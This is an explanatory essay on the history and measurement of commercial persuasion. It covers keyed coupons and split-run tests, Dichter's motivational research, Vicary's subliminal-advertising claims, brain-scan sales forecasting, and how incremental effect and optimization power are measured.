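# The growing power of commercial persuasion, from print advertising to AI-run online experiments

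## How commercial persuasion is optimized and how its power can be measured

Commercial persuasion is the effort of sellers to get people to buy, through advertisements, special offers, packaging and the choice of whom to approach. Sellers rarely know in advance which message will work, so for more than a century they have improved their results largely by trying several versions, keeping the one that sells best and dropping the rest. Optimizing means doing this faster, or with better information about potential buyers.

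The main steps, in rough order:

- Around 1900, mail-order advertisers were printing coded coupons. Each newspaper, or each version of an ad, carried its own code, and the advertiser counted which codes came back.
- In the 1920s and 1930s magazines and radio put the same ad before millions of people at once. Advertisers turned their attention from the product to the buyer, American Heritage (2026) recounts, and found ways to exploit the public's insecurities.
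- Television reached a mass audience after 1945. Market researchers were meanwhile borrowing from clinical psychology, sociology and anthropology to find out why people buy, a practice called motivational research, which the history *The birth of consumer behavior* places in the 1940s and 1950s.
- From about 2000, websites began running online tests, in which different visitors saw different versions of a page or an ad.
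- By the 2010s, ad platforms were using machine learning, programs that find patterns in past data, to predict which person would respond to which ad.
- In the 2020s advertisers began to use generative AI to make the ads themselves. The text comes from large language models, AI systems that learn from text and can write and converse.

Television made the effect of advertising harder to measure. A coupon showed the advertiser which ad had drawn the reply, but a television commercial, though it reached far more people, drew no reply that could be traced. Twenty years into the television age, Krugman (1965), in *The Impact of Television Advertising*, complained that no significant body of research connected advertising to attitudes, or attitudes to sales. Krugman, a research executive in the advertising business, knew that a clean test would require a client willing to black out its advertising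 in whole cities, other cities that were correctly matched to them, and a panel of consumers who did not move away or stop answering. Online testing again let advertisers trace responses to individual ads, and it made each trial cheap.

### What an ad adds

Suppose 1,000 people see an ad and 20 of them buy the product. Advertisers call the action they want, here a purchase, a conversion, so the conversion rate is 2%. If 18 of the 20 would have bought without the ad, the ad caused two purchases. Its incremental effect, the change in behaviour compared with what the same people would have done without it, is two in 1,000, or 0.2 percentage points. Its lift, the increase relative to the 18 purchases that would have happened anyway, is 11%. An advertiser who credits the ad with all 20 purchases overstates its effect tenfold.

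The gap between conversion and incremental effect matters most when advertisers start optimizing. Suppose a targeting system finds another 1,000 people, of whom 50 buy, including 49 who would have bought without the ad. The conversion rate has risen to 5%, but the incremental effect has fallen to 0.1 percentage points and the lift to about 2%. A system optimized for conversions will choose this second audience, though the ad had half as much effect there. The click-through rate, the share of people who click an ad or button after seeing it, is an even poorer guide to the ad's effect on sales, since many people click and never buy and others buy without clicking.

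Nobody can observe the 18 directly, so advertisers usually estimate them by withholding the ad from a randomly chosen group and counting how many of those people buy. An A/B test also uses random assignment. A computer assigns users at random to two or more versions of an ad, called variants, and the advertiser compares the results. The variants often differ in their creative, the trade's word for an ad's words, images, sound or video.

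Detecting small effects takes very large tests. Suppose the true purchase rates in two groups are 2.0% and 1.8%. With 1,000 people in each group, the expected difference is two buyers, but luck alone typically moves each group's count by four or five in either direction. The chance that a test detects an effect of a given size, if the effect exists, is its statistical power. For 80% power at the customary 5% significance level, an advertiser needs roughly 75,000 people in each group.

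Random assignment can also fail without anyone noticing. Ad platforms often show each version of an ad to the people their software expects to respond to it, so one version might reach mostly young men and another mostly retired women. This is called divergent delivery, and it mixes the effect of the ad with the effect of the audience.

### Search, effect and total influence

Optimization power is how well a process can pick, from many possible messages, offers and audiences, those that most raise a chosen measure. The phrase comes from writing on artificial intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI risk, proposed measuring it in bits in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). His method ranks all possible outcomes by preference, finds the share that are at least as good as the one achieved, and takes the base-2 logarithm of one over that share. Hitting a one-in-a-thousand outcome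 takes about 10 bits, and a one-in-a-million outcome about 20. A later review of such proposals, *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, compares the achieved outcome with a default, which is what would happen if the agent did nothing or took some standard action. In advertising, that default is the 18 purchases.

Bits measure how rare a choice is, not how much it is worth. An advertiser who tries 1,000 slogans and correctly identifies the best has exerted about 10 bits of optimization power, but if the slogans are all nearly as good as one another, the best one earns almost nothing extra. So search capacity, the number of options an advertiser can try and measure in a given time, is only one of the things that determine optimization power, and high optimization power doesn't guarantee a large effect.

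The benefit of testing more variants depends on how their effects are distributed. If measurement is perfect and effects follow a bell curve, the best of 10 variants will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 1,000 about 3.2, and the best of a million about 4.9. Going from 1,000 trials to a million therefore increases the winner's advantage by only half. The gain is much larger if the effects have a fat tail, meaning that rare, very large values account for much of the total. For example, if the chance of exceeding a value is inversely proportional to the square of that value, the best of a million is typically about 30 times as good as the best of 1,000. Real tests are also noisy, so some variants win only by chance.

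Writers on AI risk care about advertising because it is a large, well-funded search for inputs that trigger human drives. In *Superstimuli and the Collapse of Western Civilization* (2007), Yudkowsky argued that a market will supply the most engaging video games that can be sold, whatever they do to the most engaged players. He compared these games to a candy bar, which has more sugar, salt and fat than anything in the environment where human taste evolved. Hendlin's *I Am a Fake Loop* (2018) similarly argues that marketing mimics the signs that set off evolved instincts and selects among them for profit alone. AI systems that write, place and test ads could make this search much faster. The analogy with sugar does not show whether there are undiscovered ads that work many times better than existing ones.

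Total influence is everything that all the exposures together change. If the effect of each exposure halves while the number of exposures quadruples, total influence roughly doubles. Total influence can also be smaller than the sum of the separately measured effects. If two soft-drink makers each win 2,000 customers from the other, each would measure a real incremental effect, though nobody drinks more than before. A common summary figure for a whole brand is the advertising elasticity, the percentage change in sales that follows a 1% change in advertising. At an elasticity of 0.1, a firm that advertises 10% more sells about 1% more. Resistance is everything that reduces an ad's effect on its audience, including scepticism, inattention, avoidance and blocking.

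### Packard's warning and Bauer's reply

The argument over which side is gaining took a lasting form in 1957 and 1958. *The Hidden Persuaders*, by the American journalist Vance Packard (1957), warned of "the growing power of our persuaders". Packard wrote that advertisers were using psychiatry and the social sciences to steer buying habits, mostly without buyers being aware of it, and that two thirds of the country's hundred largest advertisers had already geared campaigns to this approach. Packard had hoped to sell 12,000 copies, but by 1975 there were three million in print.

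Packard's evidence that the methods worked was mostly that businesses paid for them. He reasoned that people who would kill a million-dollar television programme because its rating dropped a few points would not use such research if they had a better tool. This is reasonable evidence of what the buyers of research believed, but weak evidence about consumers. A survey cited in the same passage weakens the argument further, since marketing executives turned out to have been right, or substantially right, only 58% of the time. A writer in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, later remarked that Packard had assumed the persuaders were successful. This is a little harsh, since Packard called them "still quite a way from being infallible", but the book has no measure of what a campaign changed.

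Raymond Bauer, a social scientist at Harvard Business School, responded in the *Harvard Business Review* in the autumn of 1958 with an article called "The Limits of Persuasion". He made a similar case in a talk reported by the Harvard Crimson, the university's student newspaper. Bauer told the audience that fear of mind control springs from a "perpetual hope and horror", and that by the 1930s psychologists and psychiatrists were already taking the place of witches and devils. He also disputed that the motives in question were irrational. He argued that buying a car for status is as rational as buying one for transport, and that an advertiser who appeals to status brings that motive into the open, where the buyer can think about it. Appeals to truly unconscious motives, he said, tend to provoke a defensive reaction. He thought brainwashing may work when many people pressure one person, but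 probably fails when one person tries it on many. Because the research had taught consumers as well as persuaders, he said, it could be argued that the consumer was "harder to reach than ever".

The history gives Bauer some support. Stefan Schwarzkopf's encyclopedia entry *Hidden Persuaders* traces the idea of subtle manipulation by advertisers to the first decades of the twentieth century. Krugman recalled that after the First World War people equated exposure to mass media with persuasion, and that by 1965 experts thought the media's power was limited. But a fear that was premature before can still be correct about a later method. The *Crimson*'s report also included no figures to support the claim that consumers were harder to reach.

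The two writers agreed more than their reputations suggest. Packard also thought the public was growing more sceptical, and he gave this as a major reason ad men turned to hidden appeals: "They wanted to bypass our conscious guard." He ends the book by assuring readers that "we can choose not to be persuaded", and that people who learn to recognize a persuader's devices develop a reflex against them. Both writers describe advertisers and audiences adjusting to each other, but they disagree about who adjusts faster.

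Krugman's lecture raised a third possibility, that most audiences don't resist advertising at all. Much television advertising is trivial, he argued, and viewers learn it roughly as they learn nonsense syllables, forgetting it quickly but retaining a little more with each repetition. Repetition may change which of a product's qualities comes to mind first without changing anyone's opinion of the product. People who thought of a brand as reliable may come to think of it as modern, and the change may not show until they see the package in a store. Krugman offered this as a model that needed testing. The supporting evidence was indirect, chiefly the finding that people remember the first and last commercials in a series best, as they do with nonsense material.

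These views imply different measured effects over time. If Packard was right, the effect of a typical exposure should rise as methods improve, or at least hold steady while scepticism grows, and hidden appeals should outsell open ones. If Bauer was right, a new technique should work well at first and then fade as buyers learn to recognize it, and the effect per exposure should stay flat or fall even as advertisers search through far more options. On either view, a warning should help people resist. If Krugman was right, a warning should do little for trivial purchases, because the viewer was never arguing with the ad, and attitude surveys should miss effects that show up in sales records.

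A falling effect per exposure would not by itself prove Bauer right. When exposures get cheaper, advertisers buy more of them, including weak ones, and the average effect drops even if each person is as persuadable as before. Estimates also fall when researchers replace crude comparisons with randomized tests, which exclude purchases people would have made anyway. Older published figures may also be too high because positive or significant results are more likely to be published (publication selection bias). The cleanest comparisons over time use the same method of measurement throughout, and few records from Packard's day allow that.

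## Motivational research, subliminal advertising and brain scans

Packard feared that sellers could influence buyers without their noticing. Since the 1940s sellers have paid for several methods based on that idea, including long interviews modelled on psychoanalysis, messages flashed too briefly to read, and scans of volunteers' brains. Interviews and scans collect information from a small group, and the public later sees an ordinary ad, whereas a subliminal message is meant to act on the buyer directly. Each method should be judged by how many extra purchases it causes, and there is much less evidence on this than the methods' fame would suggest.

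### Depth interviews and projective tests

Motivational research began with the complaint that people often don't give survey interviewers their real reasons. Asked why they don't buy a product, they tend to give an answer that sounds sensible and reflects well on them. The real reason may be one they would rather not admit or have never put into words. Ernest Dichter, a Viennese psychologist who arrived in New York in 1938 and became the best-known practitioner, tried to uncover such reasons with depth interviews, which often lasted several hours. The interviewer encouraged people to talk about themselves and say whatever came to mind, and Dichter's staff then worked out what the product meant to them. Dichter also used projective techniques, in which the interviewer asks people to make sense of something ambiguous, such as a vague story. In theory, they fill the gaps with their own feelings.

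Mason Haire published the clearest example of a projective test in marketing in 1950. Most people who did not use Nescafé instant coffee told Haire that they disliked the flavour. Haire suspected a polite excuse and wrote two shopping lists of seven items, identical except that one included Nescafé and the other Maxwell House ground coffee. Fifty married women read each list, unaware that there were two, and described the woman who had bought the groceries. *List Valence and Haire's Shopping List Projective Technique* (Anderson, 1975) reports that 48% of the women who saw the Nescafé list called the shopper lazy and 16% said she was not a good wife, compared with 4% and none of those who saw the Maxwell House list. Haire concluded that instant coffee suffered from its reputation as a shortcut for women who neglected their duties.

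Later studies mostly failed to reproduce Haire's result. Webster and von Pechmann repeated the test in 1968, after corresponding with Haire about the method, and found no significant difference on any of the six traits that had separated the two shoppers. At about the same time, Sheth found a difference only on laziness, and it was smaller than Haire's. Arndt, in Norway in 1971, found one significant difference among 19 traits, which is about what chance alone would produce at the usual 5% level. Webster, von Pechmann and Arndt thought convenience foods had become respectable. That is plausible, and it would mean that Haire had measured an attitude people really held in 1950.

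Other experiments raised doubts about the test. In 1957 Westfall, Boyd and Campbell read housewives short descriptions, such as "the poorest cook you know", and asked which kind of coffee each woman described would make. The answers largely matched Haire's, except on thrift, where they pointed the opposite way, so a fairly direct question produced most of the same findings as his indirect one. In 1968 Hill replaced the baking powder on the Nescafé list with salt, and the share of unflattering descriptions rose. Anderson tested 60 married women and found, on three of eight rating scales, that the impression a product gave depended on what else was on the list. In *The Validity of Haire's Shopping List Projective Techniques*, Anderson (1978) warned that the method might not be a valid way to learn how people see a product's users. Projective tests used in clinical psychology have raised similar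 doubts. In *The Scientific Status of Projective Techniques*, Lilienfeld, Wood and Garb reviewed three of them, including the Rorschach inkblots, and called their scientific status "highly controversial".

Dichter's work on Ivory soap shows how such interviews turned into a campaign. Compton, the agency that advertised Ivory for Procter & Gamble, commissioned the study in 1939. Dichter got several dozen young men and women, some of them at YMCAs, to talk about what it was like to take a bath, instead of counting people's reasons for buying or not buying the brand, as was usual. According to Horowitz, in *The Birth of a Salesman*, he came away thinking that a bath or shower often came before a special occasion, and that it was both a ritual of purification and one of the few times when a puritanical American felt free to enjoy touching his or her own body. He also thought soap had a personality,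 apart from its price and smell, that ads could build on. The campaign took up the idea of washing away the past with the line "Be Smart and Get a Fresh Start with Ivory Soap."

It is easy to trace how the interviews led to the slogan, but nobody has documented that the slogan increased sales. Schwarzkopf and Gries (2010), in *Ernest Dichter and Motivation Research*, report that the slogan soon vanished from Ivory's advertising, and that Compton's research director reputedly found Dichter's results rather useless. Yet in a 1947 book for general readers, Dichter took credit for helping Ivory's makers sell more, according to Horowitz's summary.

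Dichter's most celebrated study, for Chrysler's Plymouth cars, calls for similar caution. He interviewed 100 consumers and reported that convertibles, though only 2% of sales, drew customers into showrooms. Middle-aged men in particular associated them with youth and freedom, but then bought a sedan. Dichter later said the study had led Chrysler to place the first car ads in women's magazines, but Horowitz found car ads in the *Ladies' Home Journal* from early 1938, before the study began. Researchers can no longer check most of the interviews because Dichter threw out the records of tens of thousands of them, probably around 1970. Where quotations survive in the reports, Horowitz often found that Dichter's interpretation differed from what people had said.

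Alfred Politz, a market researcher and Dichter's arch-rival, called the approach "pseudo-science" in 1956. Researchers on the statistical side argued, roughly, that a psychoanalyst looks for what sets one patient apart and deals with forces strong enough to make that person ill, while a soap maker deals with weak preferences and cares only about the ones that millions of people share. Long interviews with a few dozen people may suggest what those preferences are, but it takes a large sample to find out whether they are real and how common they are. Sceptics also complained that it was hard to connect what people said in interviews with what they did in the shop. The objection about samples is sound, but some of the hostility was commercial, since the two camps competed for the same budgets, and some was prejudice against Dichter, a Jewish immigrant whom one advertising man mocked as "Herr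 Doktor Dichter".

Historians have been kinder to motivational research than to Dichter. Fullerton (2007), in *‘Mr. MASS motivations himself’*, checked Dichter's career against archives and concluded that much of what he claimed was inaccurate, that he was not particularly well versed in psychoanalysis, and that he took ideas from the originators of motivational research without acknowledging them. Fullerton did credit him with a creative, intuitive way of portraying consumers that still influences people who write ads. Fullerton's later history, *The birth of consumer behavior*, argues that accounts of the field have given Dichter too much prominence. Stern, in *The Importance of Being Ernest*, honours Dichter as a pioneer. *Remembering motivation research* (2006) traces the movement's rise and decline and presents it as an early form of interpretive consumer research, which studies what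 goods mean to the people who buy them. On that view, the movement aimed to understand consumers, and sales figures are not the right test of its work.

Dichter's clients defended him on practical grounds. *Fortune* magazine reported in 1956 that many executives thought his Freudian remarks sounded like "tommyrot", yet those who used his services readily admitted his insights were often brilliant, and he produced so many ideas that a client needed only one good one. Dichter gave advertisers more messages to try, and perhaps better ones, but he did not show which message sold. Some of his competitors were more careful. Packard reported that Herta Herzog, another researcher from Vienna, followed up her depth interviews with questionnaires given to as many as 3,000 people. That deals with the sampling objection, though a questionnaire records answers, not purchases.

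No controlled sales test of motivational research seems to exist. In 1965 Krugman was still calling the matched-city experiments that could have provided one "that famous pie in the sky". The evidence therefore doesn't show that the method was as powerful as Packard believed, or that it was useless. Dichter's firm had revenues of about $1 million a year by the late 1950s, but that only shows that clients believed in the method. Packard helped persuade them. Horowitz writes that after advertising people read *The Hidden Persuaders*, Dichter got calls from all over the country, and some people assumed that he had paid Packard for the publicity.

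### Vicary's cinema and the laboratory

At a press conference on 12 September 1957, an independent market researcher named James Vicary said that a special projector had flashed the words "Eat popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" onto a cinema screen in Fort Lee, New Jersey, every five seconds during the film *Picnic*, for six weeks that summer. The flashes were subliminal, meaning below the threshold of conscious awareness. Vicary claimed that Coca-Cola sales had risen by 18% and popcorn sales by about 58%. Some retellings give the percentages to a decimal place. Scientific American's *How Advertisements Manipulate Behavior* gives the length of each flash as three milliseconds, while *The Cargo Cult Science of Subliminal Persuasion* (Pratkanis, 1992) gives it as a third of a millisecond. Vicary never published a report of the experiment, so nobody can settle these differences or say what the increases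 were measured against.

The public was furious. Norman Cousins, editor of the *Saturday Review*, proposed attaching the invention to the next nuclear bomb due for testing. Britain and Australia banned subliminal advertising, and the National Association of Broadcasters forbade its American members to use it. Scientific American repeats one of the legends about the affair, that *The Hidden Persuaders* described Vicary's claims in detail, but the book came out in April, five months before the press conference.

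Advertisers, psychologists and the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American broadcasting, doubted the claims from the start and asked for proof. When Vicary staged demonstrations, the machine sometimes broke down, and when it worked the audience felt little urge to obey the messages. In 1958 the Advertising Research Foundation pressed him to release his data and describe his procedures, but no write-up followed. Henry Link, president of the Psychological Corporation, challenged him to a controlled test supervised by an independent firm, and purchases of Coke and popcorn did not change. The Canadian Broadcasting Corporation also ran a trial, flashing "Phone Now" 352 times during a popular Sunday-night programme, and telephone use did not go up. Close to 500 viewers wrote in to guess the message and none got it right, but almost half said they had felt hungry or thirsty during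 the show, apparently because they had heard about Vicary's popcorn claims.

In 1962 Vicary told the trade paper *Advertising Age* that his firm had done no research beyond what a patent application required, and that he'd had only a small amount of data, "too small to be meaningful". Pratkanis, a psychologist, takes the interview as an admission that Vicary made up the study to attract customers to a failing business. The words Pratkanis quotes could also mean that Vicary ran a tiny trial and exaggerated its size. Either way, there was no experiment on thousands of cinemagoers. The interview got far less attention than the original claim. By the early 1980s, 81% of Americans in a survey had heard of subliminal advertising, and more than two thirds of them believed that it sold products.

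Pratkanis and colleagues later ran an experiment that may help explain why the belief survives. They gave volunteers tapes of classical music with inaudible messages that the manufacturers said would improve either memory or self-esteem, and mislabeled half the tapes. After five weeks of daily listening, neither had changed. But people who thought they had a memory tape were more likely to believe their memory was better, whichever tape they had.

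Vicary's hoax left open whether subliminal advertising could work, and by the 1990s there were enough genuine experiments to combine. Trappey (1996), in *A Meta-Analysis of Consumer Choice and Subliminal Advertising*, combined 23 results from nine journal articles. Participants had seen a hidden brand name or image and then chosen between products, ranked them or said what they intended to buy. Trappey excluded Vicary's study because it lacked the necessary statistics. The combined correlation between exposure and choice was r = 0.0585, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means that exposure fully determines choice. Trappey concluded that subliminal advertising is ineffective.

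That sceptical conclusion is right, but the size of the correlation is a poor reason for it. A correlation of 0.0585 corresponds to about 53 people in 100 choosing the brand after the hidden message, against 47 in 100 without it, a gain most drinks companies would welcome. A better reason is that the effect may not exist. Trappey marks only three of the 23 results as statistically significant support. Four results from a single article, each with a sample of 425, ranged from clearly negative to clearly positive. Ten others also came from one article, each with a sample of 106, yet they all entered the average as separate tests. If journals were more likely to publish positive findings, the true average is lower still.

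Psychologists returned to the question after 2000 with a more modest hypothesis, that a hidden message might influence a choice people were already about to make. In 2001, Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues flashed the words "cola" and "drink" at students during an attention test. The students became more likely to ask for a drink, but no more likely to ask for a cola. One explanation is that Coca-Cola comes to mind first anyway, so a reminder adds nothing.

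Karremans, Stroebe and Claus (2006), in *Beyond Vicary's fantasies*, therefore chose Lipton Ice, an iced tea that people considered a good thirst quencher but seldom their first choice. Participants did a task on a computer while either the brand name or a string of nonsense letters flashed up repeatedly for 23 milliseconds at a time. They then chose between Lipton Ice and mineral water. In a second experiment, the researchers made half of the participants thirsty with salt drops. Among thirsty people, more than 80% of those shown the hidden name picked the tea, compared with 30% of those not shown it. Among people who weren't thirsty, the figures were about half and 20%. A Scientific American article by one of the experimenters describes the effect as limited to thirsty people. But the jump from 20% to about half among the others is also large, and perhaps the groups were too small to establish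 it.

In 2011 the same team found that the hidden name worked only on thirsty people who liked Lipton Ice but did not drink it regularly. Embedding it in a disturbing scene from *Trainspotting*, a film about heroin addicts, made thirsty viewers choose the tea less often. In a 2013 experiment a warning shielded participants from the effect, according to The Psychologist, but the magazine noted that the link between the warning and the decision was obvious in the experiment and would be less clear in real life. Participants also chose soon after the flashes, and the experimenters thought it unlikely that a subliminal television ad could change what people bought on a shopping trip days later. They compared their results to the ordinary influence of a shop's surroundings. In a British supermarket, customers more often bought French wine when French accordion music was playing, and very few could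 recall hearing any music.

Even this limited effect now looks doubtful. Huestegge's *Effects of subliminal brand priming on subsequent consumer choice* describes an attempt to repeat it with 230 people, some thirsty and some not, that found signs of an effect in parts of the data. To check, the researchers ran a second experiment on 146 people, making them all as thirsty as they could because the effect should be strongest in thirsty people, and found no effect. This is a conference abstract with few details, but its samples are reasonably large and its second experiment was a fair test.

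There seems to be no newer meta-analysis of subliminal messages and brand choice. The closest is *Priming Behavior* (2023) by Dai and colleagues, which pooled 351 studies of whether incidental words or other cues influenced what people did next. It found a moderate average effect of a little over a third of a standard deviation. Many of the studies used cues that people could see, and most had nothing to do with brands, so they give only weak support to the idea that hidden ads work.

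### Brain scans as sales forecasts

Schwarzkopf and Gries trace a line from Dichter to neuromarketing in the title of their closing chapter. Dichter and neuromarketers share a distrust of what people say about themselves. Neuromarketers measure brain activity to predict which products or ads will do well. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen, which lag the activity of small brain regions by several seconds. Electroencephalography (EEG) records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. It is much faster and cheaper than fMRI, but poor at showing where in the brain the activity comes from.

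To forecast a market, researchers show the same ads, songs or products to a small group, typically a few dozen people. For each item, they average the group's response in a chosen brain region, most often the nucleus accumbens, a small part of the ventral striatum, deep in the brain, that becomes active when people expect a reward. Then they check whether the items with the strongest average response did best in the outside world. The sample size for this forecast is the number of items, so if 30 people watch 40 ads, even the best scanner gives the researchers only 40 data points for forecasting sales.

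An influential early experiment predicted only the choices of the people being scanned. In *Neural Predictors of Purchases*, Knutson, Rick and colleagues (2007) showed 26 adults a series of products, then the price of each, and asked whether they wanted to buy. Some of the decisions counted for real. Activity in the nucleus accumbens rose for products people liked, and activity in the insula, a region linked to unpleasant feelings, rose when the price seemed too high. From brain activity alone, the researchers could predict about 60% of the decisions, compared with 50% by guessing. People's own ratings of the products were far better predictors, and adding the scans to them improved the prediction reliably but only slightly.

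Berns and Moore (2012), in *A Neural Predictor of Cultural Popularity*, tested whether brain scans of a small group could predict sales in the wider market. In a scanner, 27 adolescents had listened to short clips of 120 songs, mostly by little-known artists, and rated how much they liked them. The researchers followed the songs' sales over the next three years. The ratings did not predict sales, but activity in the ventral striatum did, though weakly. Knutson and colleagues had found the opposite about the value of asking people. The result calls for caution because the team had run the scans for a study of how peers influence taste and thought of the sales comparison only later. Such an analysis is more likely to turn up a chance pattern than one planned in advance.

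The most thorough comparison of methods is by Venkatraman, Dimoka and colleagues (2015), in *Predicting Advertising Success Beyond Traditional Measures*. They tried to predict the advertising elasticity of 37 television commercials, each 30 seconds long, using questionnaires, reaction-time tests, eye tracking, bodily measures (such as heart rate), EEG and fMRI. Of these, fMRI added most to what the questionnaires already explained, and activity in the ventral striatum was again the best single predictor. But the team had to estimate the elasticities from past records of sales and advertising, not from randomized tests, so any error in those estimates also affects the fMRI result. The sample of 37 ads is also small for comparing six methods.

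EEG has also had some success. Boksem and Smidts (2015) recorded it from around 30 people watching film trailers and found that it improved predictions of both the viewers' own preferences and the films' box-office takings, compared with using only what viewers said they liked. The study used only 18 trailers, so the box-office result could easily change with a different set.

Newer studies have moved to online markets, where outcomes are easy to record. Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson (2017) scanned 30 people as they considered 36 appeals on a crowdfunding site. Activity in the nucleus accumbens forecast which projects would reach their funding targets weeks later, while the participants' own choices did not. Tong and colleagues (2020), including Knutson, found that brain activity in the first seconds of online videos forecast how often the public would watch them. Genevsky, Tong and Knutson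 (2025) reported that stated choices forecast the market well only when the people scanned were representative of its customers, while activity in the nucleus accumbens forecast it either way. The finding has recurred often enough to take seriously, but most of the repeats involve overlapping teams and a few dozen items each. Brain scans that forecast crowdfunding results better than questionnaires may also not do so for everyday products such as detergent.

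If brain scans can forecast how well ads will perform, they can help an agency choose among ads it has already made. Suppose it has made ten and can run only one. With a perfect forecast it would pick the best, which on average performs 1.5 standard deviations better than an ad picked at random. With an imperfect forecast, the expected gain shrinks in proportion to the correlation between forecast and true performance. If questionnaires correlate with performance at 0.2, the agency gains about 0.3 standard deviations by using them. If questionnaires and scans together reach 0.35, it gains a little over 0.5. These correlations are invented for illustration. Scans are most useful when the ads differ a lot and are expensive to run.

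Berns and Moore found that a song's later sales tracked the brain responses of 27 teenagers, but the scans did not cause those sales. Brain data can raise sales only if a firm uses them to replace the ad it would otherwise have run. To measure how much that helps, a firm would have to run the ad selected using brain scans in some randomly chosen places and the ad selected using questionnaires in others, then compare sales. None of the studies described here did this. Scans also do not help an ad slip past people's conscious guard. Viewers can still ignore the ad, argue with it or switch it off as they would any other.

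## Coupon tests, split runs and direct mail before the internet

Dichter's clients paid for ideas that nobody checked against sales. Mail-order firms had been checking their ads against sales with coded coupons for decades before he reached New York.

### The keyed coupon

The best-known account of the method is *Scientific Advertising* (1923), by the American copywriter Claude Hopkins. The advertiser puts a coupon in the ad, offering a sample, a booklet or the product itself, and gives the coupon in each version its own code, or key, such as a made-up department number in the reply address. Clerks sort the coupons by key and count them. Dividing the price of the advertising space by the number of coupons gives the cost per reply. One ad may draw many replies from people who never buy, so the advertiser also tracks who orders and compares the ads on cost per customer or per dollar of sales.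 The ad with the lowest cost then runs until another beats it.

Hopkins describes a $5 article whose ad brought in replies at 85 cents each. Another writer submitted an ad he thought better, and its replies cost $14.20 each. A third man's ad brought replies at 41 cents each for two years. At Hopkins's example volume of 250,000 replies a year, the third ad would save about $110,000 a year compared with the first. In another case, a firm selling incubators by mail enlarged its ad by half to add a row of chickens in silhouette. The ad cost 50% more and brought no extra sales.

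A mail-order firm can roughly measure how many sales an ad adds by counting the orders that come in. Without the ad, most readers would have no address to write to, so few buyers would have ordered anyway. Some might have answered another of the firm's ads, but the resulting error is probably small.

Hopkins did not invent the method. In the trade paper *Advertising & Selling* (1920), the publisher of an industrial directory was already citing tests with keyed addresses to attract advertisers. Before 1920, more than a third of general magazine ads included a return coupon, according to *The History of Copytesting*, though many advertisers used them mainly to give away samples.

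Expert judgement was a weak substitute for counting responses. *Application of the "Order of Merit Method" to Advertising* reports that when two advertising experts ranked a set of ads for Packer's Tar Soap by likely pulling power, their rankings had a correlation of only 0.64, though agreement was better for other sets of ads. Hopkins thought that an advertiser who began counting responses would often find his judgement wrong nine times in ten.

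### The split run

Two keyed ads in different newspapers reach different readers, and two ads in the same paper in different weeks run amid different weather, news and competition. Even the same ad does not bring the same return twice. George Pilibosian's *Measurement of the effects of advertising* (1947) describes one that drew 631 inquiries in April and 580 when it ran again in the same publication in December. The ad may have worn out a little, or December may have been a worse month. The drop of 51 could also be luck, since chance typically moves the difference between counts of that size by about 35.

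The split run removes most of these problems. The Advertising Research Foundation defines it as a test that places two versions of an ad in different copies of the same issue of the same publication. Many newspaper presses print from two plates in turn, so the printer can put one version on each plate and the ads alternate from copy to copy. Both versions go out in the same bundles on the same day, next to the same news, and nothing about a reader determines which one he gets. Alternating copies is not strictly random assignment, but it does nearly the same job. *The Entry of Randomized Assignment into the Social Sciences* (Jamison, 2019) dates the first randomized trials in agriculture, clinical medicine, educational psychology and social policy to the 1920s, so advertisers were not far behind scientists in running controlled tests.

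The start of the split run is hard to date. In *Ogilvy on Advertising*, the advertising executive David Ogilvy credits Richard Stanton with the invention but gives no year. The Iowa paper *Wallaces Farmer* was already printing two versions of its cover in March 1947. *Selection of Newspapers for Split-Run Tests*, published in the *Journal of Marketing* in January 1956, drew on test ads for a laxative in the *New York Daily Mirror*. By then split runs were common enough for advertisers to need advice on which papers to use.

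Ogilvy preferred the split run to interviews for choosing what an ad should promise. He would write two ads with different promises in the headline, offer a free sample at the end of each, and pick the one that drew more requests. Readers saw the promise in a real ad rather than in the artificial setting of an interview. But he noted that a split run could compare only two headlines at a time. Finding the best of 16 this way takes 15 tests.

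### How large the gaps were

Hopkins wrote that changing only an ad's headline often multiplied returns five or ten times, and that he had keyed returns for nearly 2,000 headlines on a single product. John Caples, a New York copywriter, reported in *Tested Advertising Methods* that one mail-order ad had sold 19½ times as much as another of the same size in the same publication. A bibliography in the University of Missouri Bulletin called the book probably the best available discussion of mail-order advertising.

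Both men made their living from tested advertising, and they chose their examples from very large files. A large file will contain extreme pairs even if ordinary differences are modest. If two headlines picked at random typically differ by a factor of 1.5, and their strength follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the best of 2,000 would draw about 18 times as many replies as the worst and about four times as many as a typical one. Caples's 19½ is therefore believable, but it is a poor guide to what an advertiser should expect from trying a second headline.

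One way to guard against cherry-picked examples is to pool all the results. In the 1930s Harold Rudolph published *Four Million Inquiries from Magazine Advertising*, a book based on coupon returns, and the psychologist Daniel Starch also analyzed millions of them. A single freak result has little effect on averages over so many replies. But the firms chose which ads to run, where, and with what offer, so a difference between large and small ads, for example, could also reflect the kind of firm that bought large ads.

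*What Kind of Illustration?* gives a better idea of ordinary results. It describes years of split runs in *Wallaces Farmer* and its sister paper in Wisconsin, in which interviewers asked readers what they had looked at and read. An ad for alfalfa seed with one big picture scored 32% among men, against 9% for a version with five small ones. Adding small portraits to an article on corn raised the share of men who read most of it from 54% to 72%. But pictures made no difference to a recipe page or, in Iowa, to a column on the economic outlook. Interviewers questioned about 100 men per version, according to *Using Research in Farm Publications*. With samples that small, chance alone often produces a gap of seven points, so a deeper photograph that scored 72% against 60% may have made no difference. These scores measure attention, which leaves less room for huge ratios than replies do, since a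 score of 50% can at most double. Even so, the record looks much more ordinary than the copywriters' stories.

Coupon counts were also unreliable for measuring small differences. Pilibosian warned that two ads may be hard to compare accurately unless they differ widely in pulling power. An advertiser needs about 1,700 replies to each ad to detect a 10% difference reliably, and about 160,000 to detect a 1% difference. Hopkins said that a 1% saving meant a good deal to some mail-order firms, but hardly any of them could have measured a saving that small.

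### Replies and sales

For goods sold in shops, a coupon reply is only a sign of interest, and often a poor one. The makers of Ipana toothpaste found that the great majority of their coupons came from habitual clippers, many of whom already used Ipana. An advertiser who chose the ad with the most replies could therefore end up with the ad that clippers liked best. The cost of a reply also depended on how people redeemed the coupon. Using the same ads for one product, Hopkins paid an average of 70 cents for each sample request that came by mail, but only 18 to 22 cents when people could hand in the coupon at a local store.

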